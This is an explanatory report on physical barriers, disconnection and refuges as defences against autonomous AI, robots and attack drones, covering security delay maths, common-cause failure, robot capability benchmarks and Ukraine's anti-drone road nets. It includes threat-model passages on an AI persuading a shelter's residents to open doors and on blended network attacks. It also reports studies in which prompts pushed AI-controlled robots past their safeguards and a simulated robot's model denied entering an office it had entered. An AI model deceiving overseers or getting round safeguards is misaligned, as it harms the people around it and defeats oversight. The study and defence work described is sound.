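# Physical barriers, disconnection and low-technology refuges as defences against autonomous AI

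## What the defences are meant to stop, and how to judge a barrier

Physical barriers, disconnection and low-technology refuges are simple ways to keep people out of the reach of artificial intelligence. A barrier, in the broad sense, is anything that stops an AI from affecting someone or slows it down. It can be an object such as a door or a net, a missing connection such as an unplugged pump controller, or a rule such as a ban on AI in a courtroom. The most extreme defences are whole settlements that grow their food and pass their messages without networked computers. Some defences target autonomous machines, meaning robots, vehicles or drones that choose their own movements for at least part of a task. Others target AI systems, meaning software that pursues tasks by itself, with or without a machine body.

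These proposals come from several sources. Some come from popular advice on how to escape a robot. Others come from war, where soldiers and road crews hang nets to stop small attack drones. People who plan for global disasters contributed the refuge, a prepared place where a group could survive a catastrophe. Still other proposals come from movements that want some or all of life to be free of AI, often for reasons that have little to do with survival. Defences as different as a net and a commune are hard to compare without knowing what each is meant to stop.

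### Shutting an AI in, and shutting people off

The defences in this report are meant to shut people off from an AI that is already loose. It is easy to confuse this aim with shutting an AI in, where its developers keep it on guarded computers, limit its permissions and control what leaves the building.

The same barrier can be used to contain an AI or to protect people from one. An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside, contains an AI when it surrounds the AI's own computer. Around the controls of a waterworks, it protects the people who drink the water. The two jobs differ greatly in difficulty. People containing an AI own the hardware and have a known place to guard, though a single escape may end the effort. Protecting people from an AI outside means guarding many places against something that can draw on the resources of the outside world.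 However, if one shelter fails, the next can still hold, provided the same method of attack does not work on both.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for emergencies in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, similarly puts containing the system and neutralising the threat under "response" and treats resilience separately. It also distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where an AI system deliberately works against human control, from accidental loss, where, for instance, people rely on AI for so long that they lose survival skills or control over infrastructure. A locked door helps only in the adversarial case. A town that has forgotten how to run its pumps by hand needs a hand pump and someone who can use it, and a door won't help because there is no attacker to keep out.

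### Three kinds of reach

An AI system needs some channel through which to affect the world, however clever it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists this access as one of five properties that shape what an AI could do on its own. The others are its capability, its autonomy, how long it keeps running and its skill at anticipating opponents. Barriers restrict access and leave the other four properties unchanged.

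An AI system can reach people through three kinds of channel. The first is machines it controls, such as robots or drones. The second is networks, through which it can send commands or false data to the equipment that supplies people's power, money and messages. The third is other people, who may act for it because it has persuaded, paid or threatened them, or because they trust its advice.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) made a similar division, sorting threats into physical, digital and political security, with surveillance, persuasion and deception under the last. It covered only people who misuse AI, and looked only about five years ahead. Its categories still apply to autonomous AI, because a drone or a forged message travels by the same channel whether a person or an AI system sent it.

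Of the three, machines are the most vivid and get most of the attention, which is a poor guide to where the danger lies. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a body is one channel among several, and that even a system that can only produce text has influence if people act on the text. A steel door with an internet-connected lock, for example, blocks a machine but leaves the network channel open, and anyone inside can still open the door.

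### Four grades of opponent

Security engineers describe the attacker before they design a barrier. The formal name for this description is the "design basis threat". *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists the attacker's intent, capabilities and tactics among the first information an evaluator must collect. The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) explains that the delay a barrier gives depends on both the obstacle and what the attacker can do. An estimate of how long a door will hold must therefore specify the attacker.

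For defences against AI, four grades of opponent are enough.

The weakest threat is a machine with fixed abilities. An owner can test a barrier against it once and rely on the result, because a machine that cannot climb a stair during the test will not gain the ability later.

The next kind of threat is a machine whose human owners improve it. They see where it failed and send a better one, as the makers of military drones do. Test results therefore go out of date, and a barrier that worked last spring may no longer work by autumn.

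A harder opponent is an AI system that has about human skill and is beyond human control. It can plan, change its plan, and combine all three kinds of reach. Experience with human burglars, hackers and swindlers is a fair guide to what it might try, although software can run in many copies and does not get tired.

The most capable threat is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Nobody can test a barrier against one. The IAEA evaluation guide allows expert judgement where test data are missing, but the experts should have practical experience of the threat. Nobody has that experience with a superintelligence, so any figure for how long a barrier would delay one is a guess.

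*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a different scale, which rates events instead of opponents. A "deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of the greatest severity, with human extinction as an example. Severity need not rise with the opponent's skill, since an AI system of ordinary skill in charge of a power grid could do more damage than a brilliant one with no access to anything. The grade of opponent matters for choosing a barrier, and the severity of the event matters for deciding how much to spend on it.

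### The delay rule

The standard rule of physical security is that a barrier should delay an attacker long enough for a response, because, as the IAEA handbook warns, "all barriers can eventually be defeated". Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that trains people in nuclear security, teaches that detection and response together must take less time than the attacker's task.

For example, suppose a machine is trying to reach someone in an upstairs room of a house. The times below are invented.

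| Obstacle | Minutes to get past it | Minutes left when the machine starts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | 3 | 8 |
| Staircase | 1 | 5 |
| Locked room | 4 | 4 |

Help takes seven minutes to arrive after the alarm. If the person upstairs hears the first blow on the front door, eight minutes remain and help arrives with a minute to spare. If the person wakes only when the door gives way, five minutes remain and help arrives two minutes late. The door holds for three minutes in both cases, but those minutes do not help in the second case because only delay after detection counts. A door twice as strong would not have helped someone who slept through the attack on it.

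Engineers do this sum backwards. In a training exercise from ORNL, the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the response time is 100 seconds, and students start from the end of the intruder's task and add up the time each step takes until they reach that figure. The last alarm that still leaves enough time is the "critical detection point". In the house, the alarm has to sound within a minute of the first blow, so even a very good motion sensor on the staircase would go off too late to be of use.

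Sandia National Laboratories lists four ways to improve the odds of stopping an intruder: detect the intruder earlier, lengthen the intruder's task, spend less time working out what the alarm means, and respond faster. Only the second involves a barrier, and for many households a bell on the door would help more than a thicker door.

The rule also has a version in probabilities, which the IAEA handbook gives as P_E = P_I × P_N. P_E is the chance that the whole system works. P_I is the chance that helpers arrive in time, and P_N is the chance that they then defeat the attacker. To find P_I, an analyst counts only the alarms that come early enough, and works out the chance that at least one of them goes off:

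P_I = 1 − (1 − P_1)(1 − P_2)…(1 − P_K)

Each P with a number is the chance that one of the K timely alarms detects the attacker. Suppose, again for illustration, that a dog notices the machine half the time and a door alarm catches it eight times in ten, both early enough. Then P_I is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.9. If the neighbours who respond can stop the machine six times in ten, P_E is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Civilians tend to forget the second factor, the chance that responders can stop the attacker, which for a household depends on neighbours rather than the armed response force of a nuclear site.

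A barrier can also give the people inside time to escape instead of time for help to arrive. The delay then has to last until they are out and somewhere the machine cannot follow, so a locked room with no second exit relies entirely on help. Strengthening a barrier can make escape harder, and a house that is slow to break into can also be slow to leave in a fire. The IAEA handbook notes that emergency exits must let staff out fast for safety, even though this limits how far anyone can harden them.

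The rule fits two situations poorly. First, a staircase permanently stops a machine with fixed abilities that cannot climb stairs. The warning that every barrier eventually falls applies to attackers who can get better tools. Second, an AI system may have taken over so much that nobody is left to call. Delay then helps only if something else changes in the meantime, such as the machine's battery running down or people elsewhere regaining control. A refuge is a bet that such a change will come, perhaps after years.

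### The easiest way in

A defence is only as good as its most vulnerable path. The IAEA handbook illustrates this with an imaginary site whose outer boundary has a fence and a gate, and whose inner building has two doors and two walls. Analysts work out P_I for each of the eight routes to the target and judge the site by the lowest. Suppose the house above has a ground-floor window that takes half a minute to break. The window cuts the machine's task from eight minutes to five and a half, so help that takes seven minutes to arrive will be late however early the alarm sounds. The IAEA evaluation guide notes that a simple calculation like this may show that help cannot arrive in time, which makes a more elaborate exercise unnecessary.

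The list of paths gets longer once networks and people count as routes. Nuclear planners already worry about "blended" attacks, in which someone tampers with the computers before or after a physical assault. An attacker might interfere with alarm signals or camera pictures long before anyone touches the fence, so guards see nothing wrong. In the house example, the door would still take three minutes to break, but nobody would know to send help.

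Insiders are a greater threat than outsiders. The IAEA handbook lists three advantages they have: permission to be there, authority over others, and knowledge of the defences. It also counts people who only pass on information as insiders. An AI system that can talk to one resident of a shelter may gain all three advantages without moving a machine. If a resident opens both doors, only the staircase is left in the way, and the delay falls from eight minutes to one.

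### When layers fail together

The natural answer to a weak barrier is to add another behind it. How much this helps depends on why barriers fail.

Take three barriers, each of which an attacker gets past one time in five. If the failures are independent, so that getting past one barrier makes success at the next no more likely, the attacker gets past all three 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the time. That is 8 times in 1,000. Now suppose that one skill defeats all three, and that one attacker in five has it. Each barrier on its own looks just as good as before, but the attacker gets through all of them 200 times in 1,000. The second and third barriers have added nothing. (The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured such rates for AI.)

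Most real cases lie between full independence and full dependence, and even partial dependence can make a set of barriers much weaker. Suppose one attacker in ten has the skill to get past every barrier, while the others each have an independent one-in-nine chance at each barrier. Each barrier still fails one time in five, but all three fail about 101 times in 1,000, more than twelve times as often as with full independence. A fourth barrier of the same kind lowers that only to about 100, whereas with full independence it would have cut the failures from 8 in 1,000 to fewer than 2.

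The International Electrotechnical Commission defines common-cause failure as the failure of several items from a single cause when they would otherwise be thought independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) says that it contributes significantly to the unavailability of reactor safety systems, because it can defeat the spare equipment installed for safety.

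The NRC also reports that plant operators repeatedly dismiss a machine's failure as a one-off because its twin passes a test or contains slightly different parts. The regulator does not accept that this removes the risk, since the machines may share an underlying cause of failure, such as bad maintenance, that testing the twin will not reveal. The same caution applies to a shelter where one person holds the keys to three locks from three different manufacturers. The IAEA handbook notes that the absence of attacks on a site does not prove that its defences deter attackers.

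AI researchers have had the same difficulty with their own safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm against seven ways they can fail, to see how far the failures overlap. If the failures overlapped completely, combining the techniques would give no extra protection. The IAEA handbook recommends choosing layers that require different tactics from an attacker, and barriers of different materials that require different tools.

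That remedy gets harder to apply as the opponent improves. Against a machine with fixed abilities, a door and a staircase are a sensible pair, because turning a handle and climbing steps are separate mechanical problems. If the owner upgrades the machine, one new model may solve both. An AI system with human-level skill can try to talk a resident into opening everything, so the defenders need at least one layer that no single resident can undo. Nobody can list a superintelligence's skills in advance, so a planner has no evidence for counting on 8 in 1,000 instead of 200.

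## Stopping a machine that walks or rolls

Advice on escaping a robot appeared well before any robot could chase a person. Daniel H. Wilson wrote a well-known collection of it, *How to Survive a Robot Uprising* (2005), while he was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. The book is humorous but draws on real robotics. Wilson wrote in the introduction, "Behind every bit of advice exists an area of real research" (quoted in a review by Bellush, 2019).

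Every tip relied on something that robots did badly at the time. Engineers have since fixed several of those weaknesses. Others come from physics, and those matter most to someone choosing a barrier today.

### The classic advice

Wilson generally recommended running and hiding. He advised anyone chased by a two-legged robot to head for water, because "most robots will sink in water or mud and fall through ice", a line that Publishers Weekly quoted in its 2005 review of his book, *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*. A machine full of metal and batteries is too heavy to float.

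The security writer Bruce Schneier (2006), in a blog post also called *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*, passed on more tips from someone reading about the subject. One is to choose complex, noisy surroundings, such as waterfalls or street traffic, which confuse a robot's sensors. Another is to smear yourself with mud and leaves and sit still, to hide your body heat from a heat-sensing camera. A third is to put stones in your shoes to change how you walk, because software can recognise people by their walk.

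The advice to close the door became popular later. In 2017 Fox Business published *How to Survive a Robot Apocalypse: Just Close the Door*, by the journalist Daniela Hernandez. Her source was Erik Krotkov, a roboticist who had kept score at a government robot contest. Most of the robots there had trouble opening a door and walking through it, and Krotkov said, "that's how you keep them out of your house". The robots struggled because they had clumsy hands and poor balance.

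The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis were just as dismissive of the robot threat in *Rebooting AI* (2019). According to a summary by getAbstract, they argued that robots could not turn doorknobs or climb stairs, were confused by contradictory signals, and needed to recharge their batteries. On that view, an upstairs room with the door shut would protect a person from a robot.

### The contest behind the advice

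The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US Defense Department's research agency, ended in 2015 with an outdoor course that imitated a disaster site. *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 essay in Scientific American, lists the tasks: get out of a car, enter a building, climb stairs, cross uneven ground, turn valves, and cut a hole in a wall with a saw. A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won the $2 million prize. Only three teams got their robot out of the parked car, even though it had no door.

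Fox Business reported that the robots fell forwards, backwards and sideways. One caught its foot in sand and fell. Another gripped a door handle with its claw and opened the door, but a breeze kept blowing it shut before the robot could walk through.

So the door advice had good evidence behind it in 2015. But the robots were research prototypes attempting a list of tasks, and none had been built to reach a person. Their owners were also going to improve them, so the test results would go out of date.

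### Doors and stairs since 2015

The idea that closed doors and stairs stop robots went out of date quickly. In February 2018, three months after Hernandez's article, the robot maker Boston Dynamics released a video of two dog-like robots at a closed door. As explain xkcd's *1955* describes it, one robot opens the door with an arm on its back, holds it for the other and follows it through. Marcus and Davis finished their text almost a year later, in January 2019. They could fairly reply that opening one door proves little, since their complaint was that robots fail at anything their programmers have not anticipated. Boston Dynamics has also sold Spot, a four-legged robot that climbs stairs, since 2020.

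Doors are still hard, for reasons that the roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, set out in 2025. A robot has to grip and twist the handle firmly, then move its hand along the arc of the door. If it pulls hard in any other direction, its grip slips. It must also move its whole body through the gap while its arm is busy. Holson offered medals for three doors of rising difficulty:

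- a push door with a round knob
- a push door with a lever handle that closes by itself
- a pull door with a lever handle that closes by itself

The self-closing pull door is the worst, because the robot must block it with another limb or get through before it swings back. Holson had once programmed a robot to do it, and it needed more than four minutes and a special doorstop. (The breeze in the 2015 contest had in effect turned an ordinary door into a self-closing one.)

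In October 2025 a robot from IHMC Robotics opened a round-knob door in 18 seconds, winning the medal for that task in Holson's contest. The contest had 15 tasks across five events, one of which was doors, and Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's interview with Holson, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. One of the 11 was putting a key into a lock, which Holson had assumed would need a sense of touch, but the company's robot did it with cameras alone. To teach the robot a task, operators steer it through the motions hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings.

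Under the delay rule, a delay of 18 seconds is almost useless unless help is already in the next room. An unlocked door therefore no longer stops the better machines, although it may still stop a cheap or old one.

A locked door can still stop a robot, because even one that can use a key needs to have it. The old tip conflated a handle the robot could not work with a bolt it could not break, and only the handle is no longer an obstacle.

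Holson also warns that a robot that performs well in a video may fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards coping with such changes takes about ten times as much training data. He now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, having previously thought at least fifteen.

### What the 2026 tests measured

Recent tests show how fast general skill is rising. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested general-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by having them control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, moving a box to a shelf, pouring water, loading a dishwasher and walking to a goal without disturbing a package. Each model got five practice runs per task and could keep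 only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43.

Astra's 61 successes were spread unevenly across the tasks. It succeeded every time at the piano, the abacus and a conveyor task, and every model succeeded every time at walking to the goal. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, which leaves 21 in the other 60 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. The 61% average is therefore not the chance that such a robot succeeds at a new task, and a robot that fails may keep failing however many times it tries. Nobody has measured whether one can get through a stranger's front door.

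The other prominent result that month came from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Google DeepMind's newest robot-control model ran a humanoid called Apollo 2 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in containers, with 96% success. The journalist 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reported that the trial was a proof of concept and that the companies had not disclosed how many attempts it covered or how long the task took. The robot's makers had also spent several weeks training the model for this job.

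The two figures are hard to compare because a specialised model succeeded 96% of the time at one rehearsed job, while a general model succeeded 61% of the time across ten jobs after a little practice at each. A robot intruder would need something closer to the general ability, because houses differ.

Neither test required a robot to force its way in. There were no locked doors or stairs, nobody resisted the robots, and they did not have to break anything. The testers did not measure how hard either robot can push or strike, or whether it can stay upright while doing so. Neither result shows how many minutes a particular door would hold against a particular robot.

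The closest thing to a door test in 2026 was RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading general models did worse than a specialised robot model on physical jobs such as opening doors and pouring, but better than specialised models at following instructions and understanding space. Anthropic similarly found in 2026 that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can do real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained to move. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published by MIT, says the models also leave long pauses between commands, because they take time to think and the network adds delay.

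The limitations of current robots are unreliable protection because robots are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and measures the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground also found that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

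### Skill and physics

Training can remove a machine's weaknesses in skill, sometimes overnight and in every copy at once, but its physical limits change only when someone builds a different machine. One update to Google's robot model raised the success rate at closing a toolbox lid from 0% to 93%, as reported in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Google DeepMind's previous model could already adapt to a new robot body in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Most of the classic tips relied on both weaknesses in skill and physical limits.

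| Advice | Weakness of skill | Limit of physics |
|---|---|---|
| Close and lock the door | Working the handle, holding the door open | Force needed to break the lock or the door |
| Go upstairs | Keeping balance on steps | Wheels too small for the step |
| Cross water or mud | Judging where the ground will bear weight | Weight, leaks, lack of grip |
| Hide body heat | Recognising a person from other clues | A heat camera needs a difference in temperature |
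| Choose cluttered, noisy ground | Picking out a person, choosing footholds | Loose material that slides or tangles |

Force is the limit that matters most at a door. A machine standing on a floor can push steadily only as hard as its feet or wheels grip. If it pushes harder, it slides backwards. In symbols, the largest steady horizontal push is

F = μ × m × g

where m is the machine's mass, g is the pull of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and μ describes the grip, from near 0 on ice to about 0.7 for rubber on dry concrete. A 60 kg robot on dry concrete can push with 0.7 × 60 × 9.8, or about 410 newtons, roughly the weight of a 42 kg object. On ice, with μ at 0.1, it manages about 59 newtons. A 75 kg person in rubber soles on the concrete could push back with about 510 newtons and hold the door, at least until the person tires. The robot will not tire before its battery runs out.

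Training cannot change that result, but the calculation covers only a steady push by a machine with nothing to brace against. A blow can be much stronger than a push, tools multiply force, and a heavier machine has more grip. A good bolt and a strong frame are worth having against a humanoid of a person's weight, but they help much less against a machine the size of a car.

Climbing stairs takes little energy. Lifting 60 kg up one storey of three metres takes about 1,800 joules, so a one-kilowatt-hour battery could do it 2,000 times if no energy were wasted. Legged robots were kept off stairs by a lack of skill at balancing. Stairs are still a real obstacle for machines on small wheels, and a dangerous one for the machine. In 2017 a security robot on patrol in Washington fell down a set of steps into a fountain.

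Deep water remains a more reliable defence than most of the others suggested. It stops a walking machine that isn't sealed or fitted with floats, and a better AI model won't make that machine waterproof. However, sealing a machine or adding floats is ordinary engineering, and some robots are built to operate in water. Hernandez's article mentions Thunderfish, a 1,600-pound underwater vehicle that a Canadian company tested in Lake Ontario. Water also endangers the person escaping, who may drown while swimming across a cold river.

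Mud on the skin hides body heat only for a limited time, because the mud warms up, and it does nothing against a machine with an ordinary camera that can recognise a human shape. Blinding the camera is more effective. Wilson suggested throwing mud at it, and general models in the RoboColiseum test all scored lower when the testers added noise to the picture or covered part of the lens. But Bellush points out that mud on one robot's camera doesn't help if the robot can use live pictures from a drone or a satellite.

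Clutter and noise worked as defences largely because robots perceived their surroundings poorly. In 2017 a patch of moving sunlight was enough to confuse the cameras of a robot arm at OpenAI. By 2026 Artificial Analysis was changing the lighting and the room in every scene, and the best model still succeeded in most episodes. Rough ground keeps some value because better software doesn't stop sand from sliding under a robot's foot. Bill Nace, a commenter on Schneier's post, wrote that rescue robots at real disaster sites had serious trouble with plastic bags, which wrapped around sensors and caught in motors. This is an anecdote from 2006, but it may still be relevant because mechanical problems last longer than software problems.

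### How far a robot can follow someone

Running away used to be a sound defence against humanoid robots, but the fastest can now outrun people over long distances. In 2025, the fastest humanoid in Beijing's half marathon took more than two and a half hours to cover 21.1 km, averaging less than 8.5 km/h. A person jogging at 10 km/h would have finished over twenty minutes ahead. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) reports that the winning robot in 2026 took 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Its average speed of 25.1 km/h was faster than any human has run the distance.

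Suppose that robot chases the jogger. Barez gives no battery life, so assume the battery lasts exactly as long as the race. If the crew changed it on the way, the robot's real range is shorter. In 50 minutes the robot covers 21.1 km and the jogger 8.4 km, so the jogger needs a head start of at least 12.7 km to get away. If the head start is only one kilometre, the robot closes the gap at 15.1 km/h and catches up in about four minutes.

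A shorter battery life would barely help a person fleeing a faster machine, which could catch them even if its battery lasted only five minutes. Battery life decides the outcome when the machine is about as fast as the person, or when the person is behind a door and can wait. Even then, somebody may recharge the machine or send another.

Terrain makes a bigger difference. The robot ran in its own lane on a track that its makers had mapped beforehand, with a support crew behind it. With the same one-kilometre head start, the jogger escapes if the robot's speed drops below about 11.2 km/h while the jogger keeps running at 10 km/h. Terrain that cuts the robot's speed by a little more than half without slowing the jogger therefore helps the jogger as much as an extra 11.7 km of head start on the track. Woods or rubble might slow a robot that much today, but nobody has published a race that tests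 this.

People can no longer count on outrunning a humanoid robot over short distances. In August 2026 one beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre world record at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, Fortune (2026) reported. At the games a year earlier, people steered many of the competitors with joysticks and tablets, according to The Robot Report. The sprint record is evidence of speed, which a robot can have without being able to make its own decisions.

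### What designers use now

To protect workers, factories for decades bolted industrial robot arms to the floor, mapped every path each arm could take, and surrounded the area with a cage or a laser tripwire. At a San Francisco laboratory run by the software company Autodesk, Hernandez found doors that kept robots from straying and invisible laser curtains that froze any robot crossing them. The laboratory also used a dead man's switch, a button that a person must keep squeezed for the robot to move. The robot stops when the person lets go, as they would if frightened, electrocuted or hit on the head.

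Barez, who researches AI safety at Oxford, argues that cages are poorly suited to new robots that run on general AI models. These robots plan as they go, so nobody can map their movements beforehand. He and his colleagues used text prompts alone to get several AI-controlled robots to do or plan hazardous things that the models' own safeguards should have prevented. He proposes a layer of safety that works even when the AI is wrong, including zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

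*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in the same everyday situations twice, once as text and once with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always behaved well in text. With the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary use. Still, telling a model not to enter an office is a much weaker barrier than locking the door.

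Some makers rely on the AI itself to stop the robot. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that detect a person entering their work area and stop, but warns that this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. If the model fails to notice a person, that error both creates the danger and disables the protection, which is a common-cause failure. A light-beam sensor wired directly to the motor's power supply avoids this problem because it cuts the power regardless of the model's output.

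Such devices protect people from accidents and from an AI's bad judgement. They offer little protection against an owner who wants the machine to do harm, because the owner can remove them. They also work less well on legged robots. A humanoid uses energy constantly to stay upright, and Holson points out that it falls over if it loses power. An emergency stop can therefore drop the robot's full weight on whoever pressed the button, and a safe zone has to extend at least as far as the robot is tall. Holson prefers what he calls centaur robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base. These can lose power without toppling, though they would also have more trouble with stairs.

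## Stopping a machine that flies

Stairs, mud and deep water are no obstacle to a drone. A small drone is weak, however. It pushes with its propellers instead of its feet, and part of that push has to hold it up. If the propellers can lift three times the drone's weight, the largest sideways push it can sustain in level flight is

F = m × g × √(3² − 1)

or about 2.8 times its own weight. A drone of 100 grams can therefore push about as hard as a 280-gram object presses on a table. A closed window will hold it until its battery dies, unless it carries explosives.

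### The film and the argument about it

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, released a seven-minute film called *Slaughterbots*. In the film, drones the size of a small toy choose their own victims and use a small explosive charge to fire a piece of metal through each person's skull. In one attack, a swarm breaks a few windows of the US Senate, flies in and kills the senators from one party (Weaver (2017), in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*).

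Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the film "very much science fiction" in an article that CNAS (2017) excerpted. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his list of the film's assumptions, which are that governments mass-produce tiny lethal drones, that no effective defence against them exists, that governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He rated these assumptions from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

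The film's defenders replied in January 2018. In the passages that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces, they argued that autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction, and that an arms race in them would shift power from states to groups not bound by any treaty. They called it "wishful thinking" to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

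Only one item on Scharre's list is about barriers. The rest are about what governments and terrorists will do. In his answer to the reply, Scharre wrote that people who agree on what is technically possible still disagree about how institutions will react (CNAS, 2018). That reaction matters for barriers too, because a mesh screen that would stop the film's drones works only if someone has installed it.

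Weaver took the threat more seriously than Scharre did and was more practical about defences. He estimated that he could mass-produce such drones for about $200 each. The military's research on stopping swarms was aimed at protecting convoys, but police cannot fire bullets or lasers over a city street, and a million-dollar system is far too expensive for a town hall. He wanted governments to fund defences that were cheap, safe when they missed, and not secret.

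A net fits that description fairly well. A drone that blows a hole in it has used up its explosive charge and can't kill anyone, but the hole lets the next drone in. A net meant to stop a swarm therefore needs a second net behind it or quick repair.

In 2017 both sides were arguing about a weapon that nobody had used on a large scale. Since then Russia and Ukraine have used huge numbers of small attack drones against each other, and nets have become one of the most common defences.

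### How a net stops a drone

The usual attacker in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap machine whose pilot sees through its camera. It carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target. *Ukraine installs anti-drone nets over roads to protect frontline supply routes*, an Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post, describes soldiers in the Donetsk region hanging green nets on four-metre poles along kilometres of road. Elsewhere, crews build wire-mesh canopies over the road, sometimes enclosing the sides to form a tunnel.

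A net can stop a drone by tangling its propellers. *This Anti-Drone Tech Has An Unintentional Impact On Local Wildlife* (Greenbaum, 2026) explains that the pilot usually sees the thin nylon too late to turn, and the spinning blades then wind it around themselves. Once the propellers jam, the drone cannot keep flying, whatever its pilot does. The engineering commander whom the French reporters met said instead that the drone short-circuits when it hits the net.

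A net can also set off a drone's charge too early. A charge that explodes on contact will go off at the net instead of at the vehicle. How much that helps depends on the distance between them. Under a net four metres up, a car 1.5 metres tall has 2.5 metres of air above its roof, but a lorry 3.5 metres tall has only half a metre. Blast pressure drops steeply with distance, but metal fragments lose much less of their force over a couple of metres, so a drone that explodes at the net can still kill people in an unarmoured car.

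Neither effect needs electricity or an operator. Greenbaum contrasts nets with Ukraine's drone-hunting buggies and lasers, which somebody has to bring to the right place. Under the delay rule, a net needs no alarm, because it is already in the way when the drone arrives. Much of the material is also cheap and second-hand. French fishermen, for example, have sent Ukraine their worn-out nets.

### Jamming and the missing pilot

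Armies stop many drones by jamming their radio links. A jammer fills the drone's radio frequencies with noise, which blocks both the pilot's commands and the video from the drone's camera. Jamming also works on larger weapons, including Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia fires at cities. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Built an Electronic “Dome” to Throw Russia’s Shaheds Off Course* describes equipment at hundreds of sites in Kyiv that disrupts the radio network linking these drones.

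Jamming fails when there is no radio link to break. Many Russian FPV drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, a hair-thin glass thread that carries the commands and the picture, and Greenbaum calls them "downright unjammable". A drone that guides itself to the target has no link at all, as Weaver pointed out in 2017. (If it finds its way by satellite signals, a jammer can still confuse it, but a drone that steers by camera does not need them.)

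A net can stop all three types, because each has propellers and has to reach its target. This is the main reason nets matter against autonomous machines, since jamming, the other popular defence, is useless when there is no pilot.

Nets work partly because pilots notice them late, so autonomy could still help a drone get past one. Better software might detect the nylon sooner or recognise an opening, but it can't keep a propeller spinning once the blades are tangled in fishing line.

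### Ukraine's netted roads

The largest test of nets is on the roads behind Ukraine's front line. Russia uses drones to hunt vehicles within 15 to 30 km of the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has built 822 kilometers of anti-drone road tunnels* (2026). The head of the Kherson regional administration said Russia uses 2,500 to 2,700 drones a week in that region alone. The State Special Transport Service, which builds roads and fortifications for the Defence Ministry, began covering roads with nets in April 2025.

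Officials publish two running totals, and news reports often mix them up. One starts in April 2025 and the other on 1 January 2026.

| Date | Built since April 2025 | Built since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 534 km | – |
| Mid-May 2026 | over 1,170 km | – |
| Early June 2026 | – | 822 km |
| End of July 2026 | – | over 1,184 km |
| Early September 2026 | – | 1,383 km |
| Early October 2026 | – | over 1,560 km |
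| Mid-November 2026 | over 2,200 km | – |

*The State Special Transport Service set up more than 534 km* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gives the figure for 2025 and divides it among seven regions. Sumy had the most, with 117 km, while work in Kharkiv had only just started, with 5 km. *Ukraine Shields 1,176 Kilometers of Supply Routes From Russian Drone Attacks* (Kohanets, 2026) gives the total for May. The later counts for 2026 are in *More safe kilometres* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), *В Україні антидроновим захистом облаштували понад 1300 кілометрів прифронтових доріг* (BlackSeaNews) and *Від початку року розгорнули понад 1560 кілометрів антидронового захисту ключових доріг* (Ukrinform, 2026). *На прифронтових дорогах за півтора року розгорнуто понад 2 200 км антидронового захисту* (Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine, 2026) gives the latest total.

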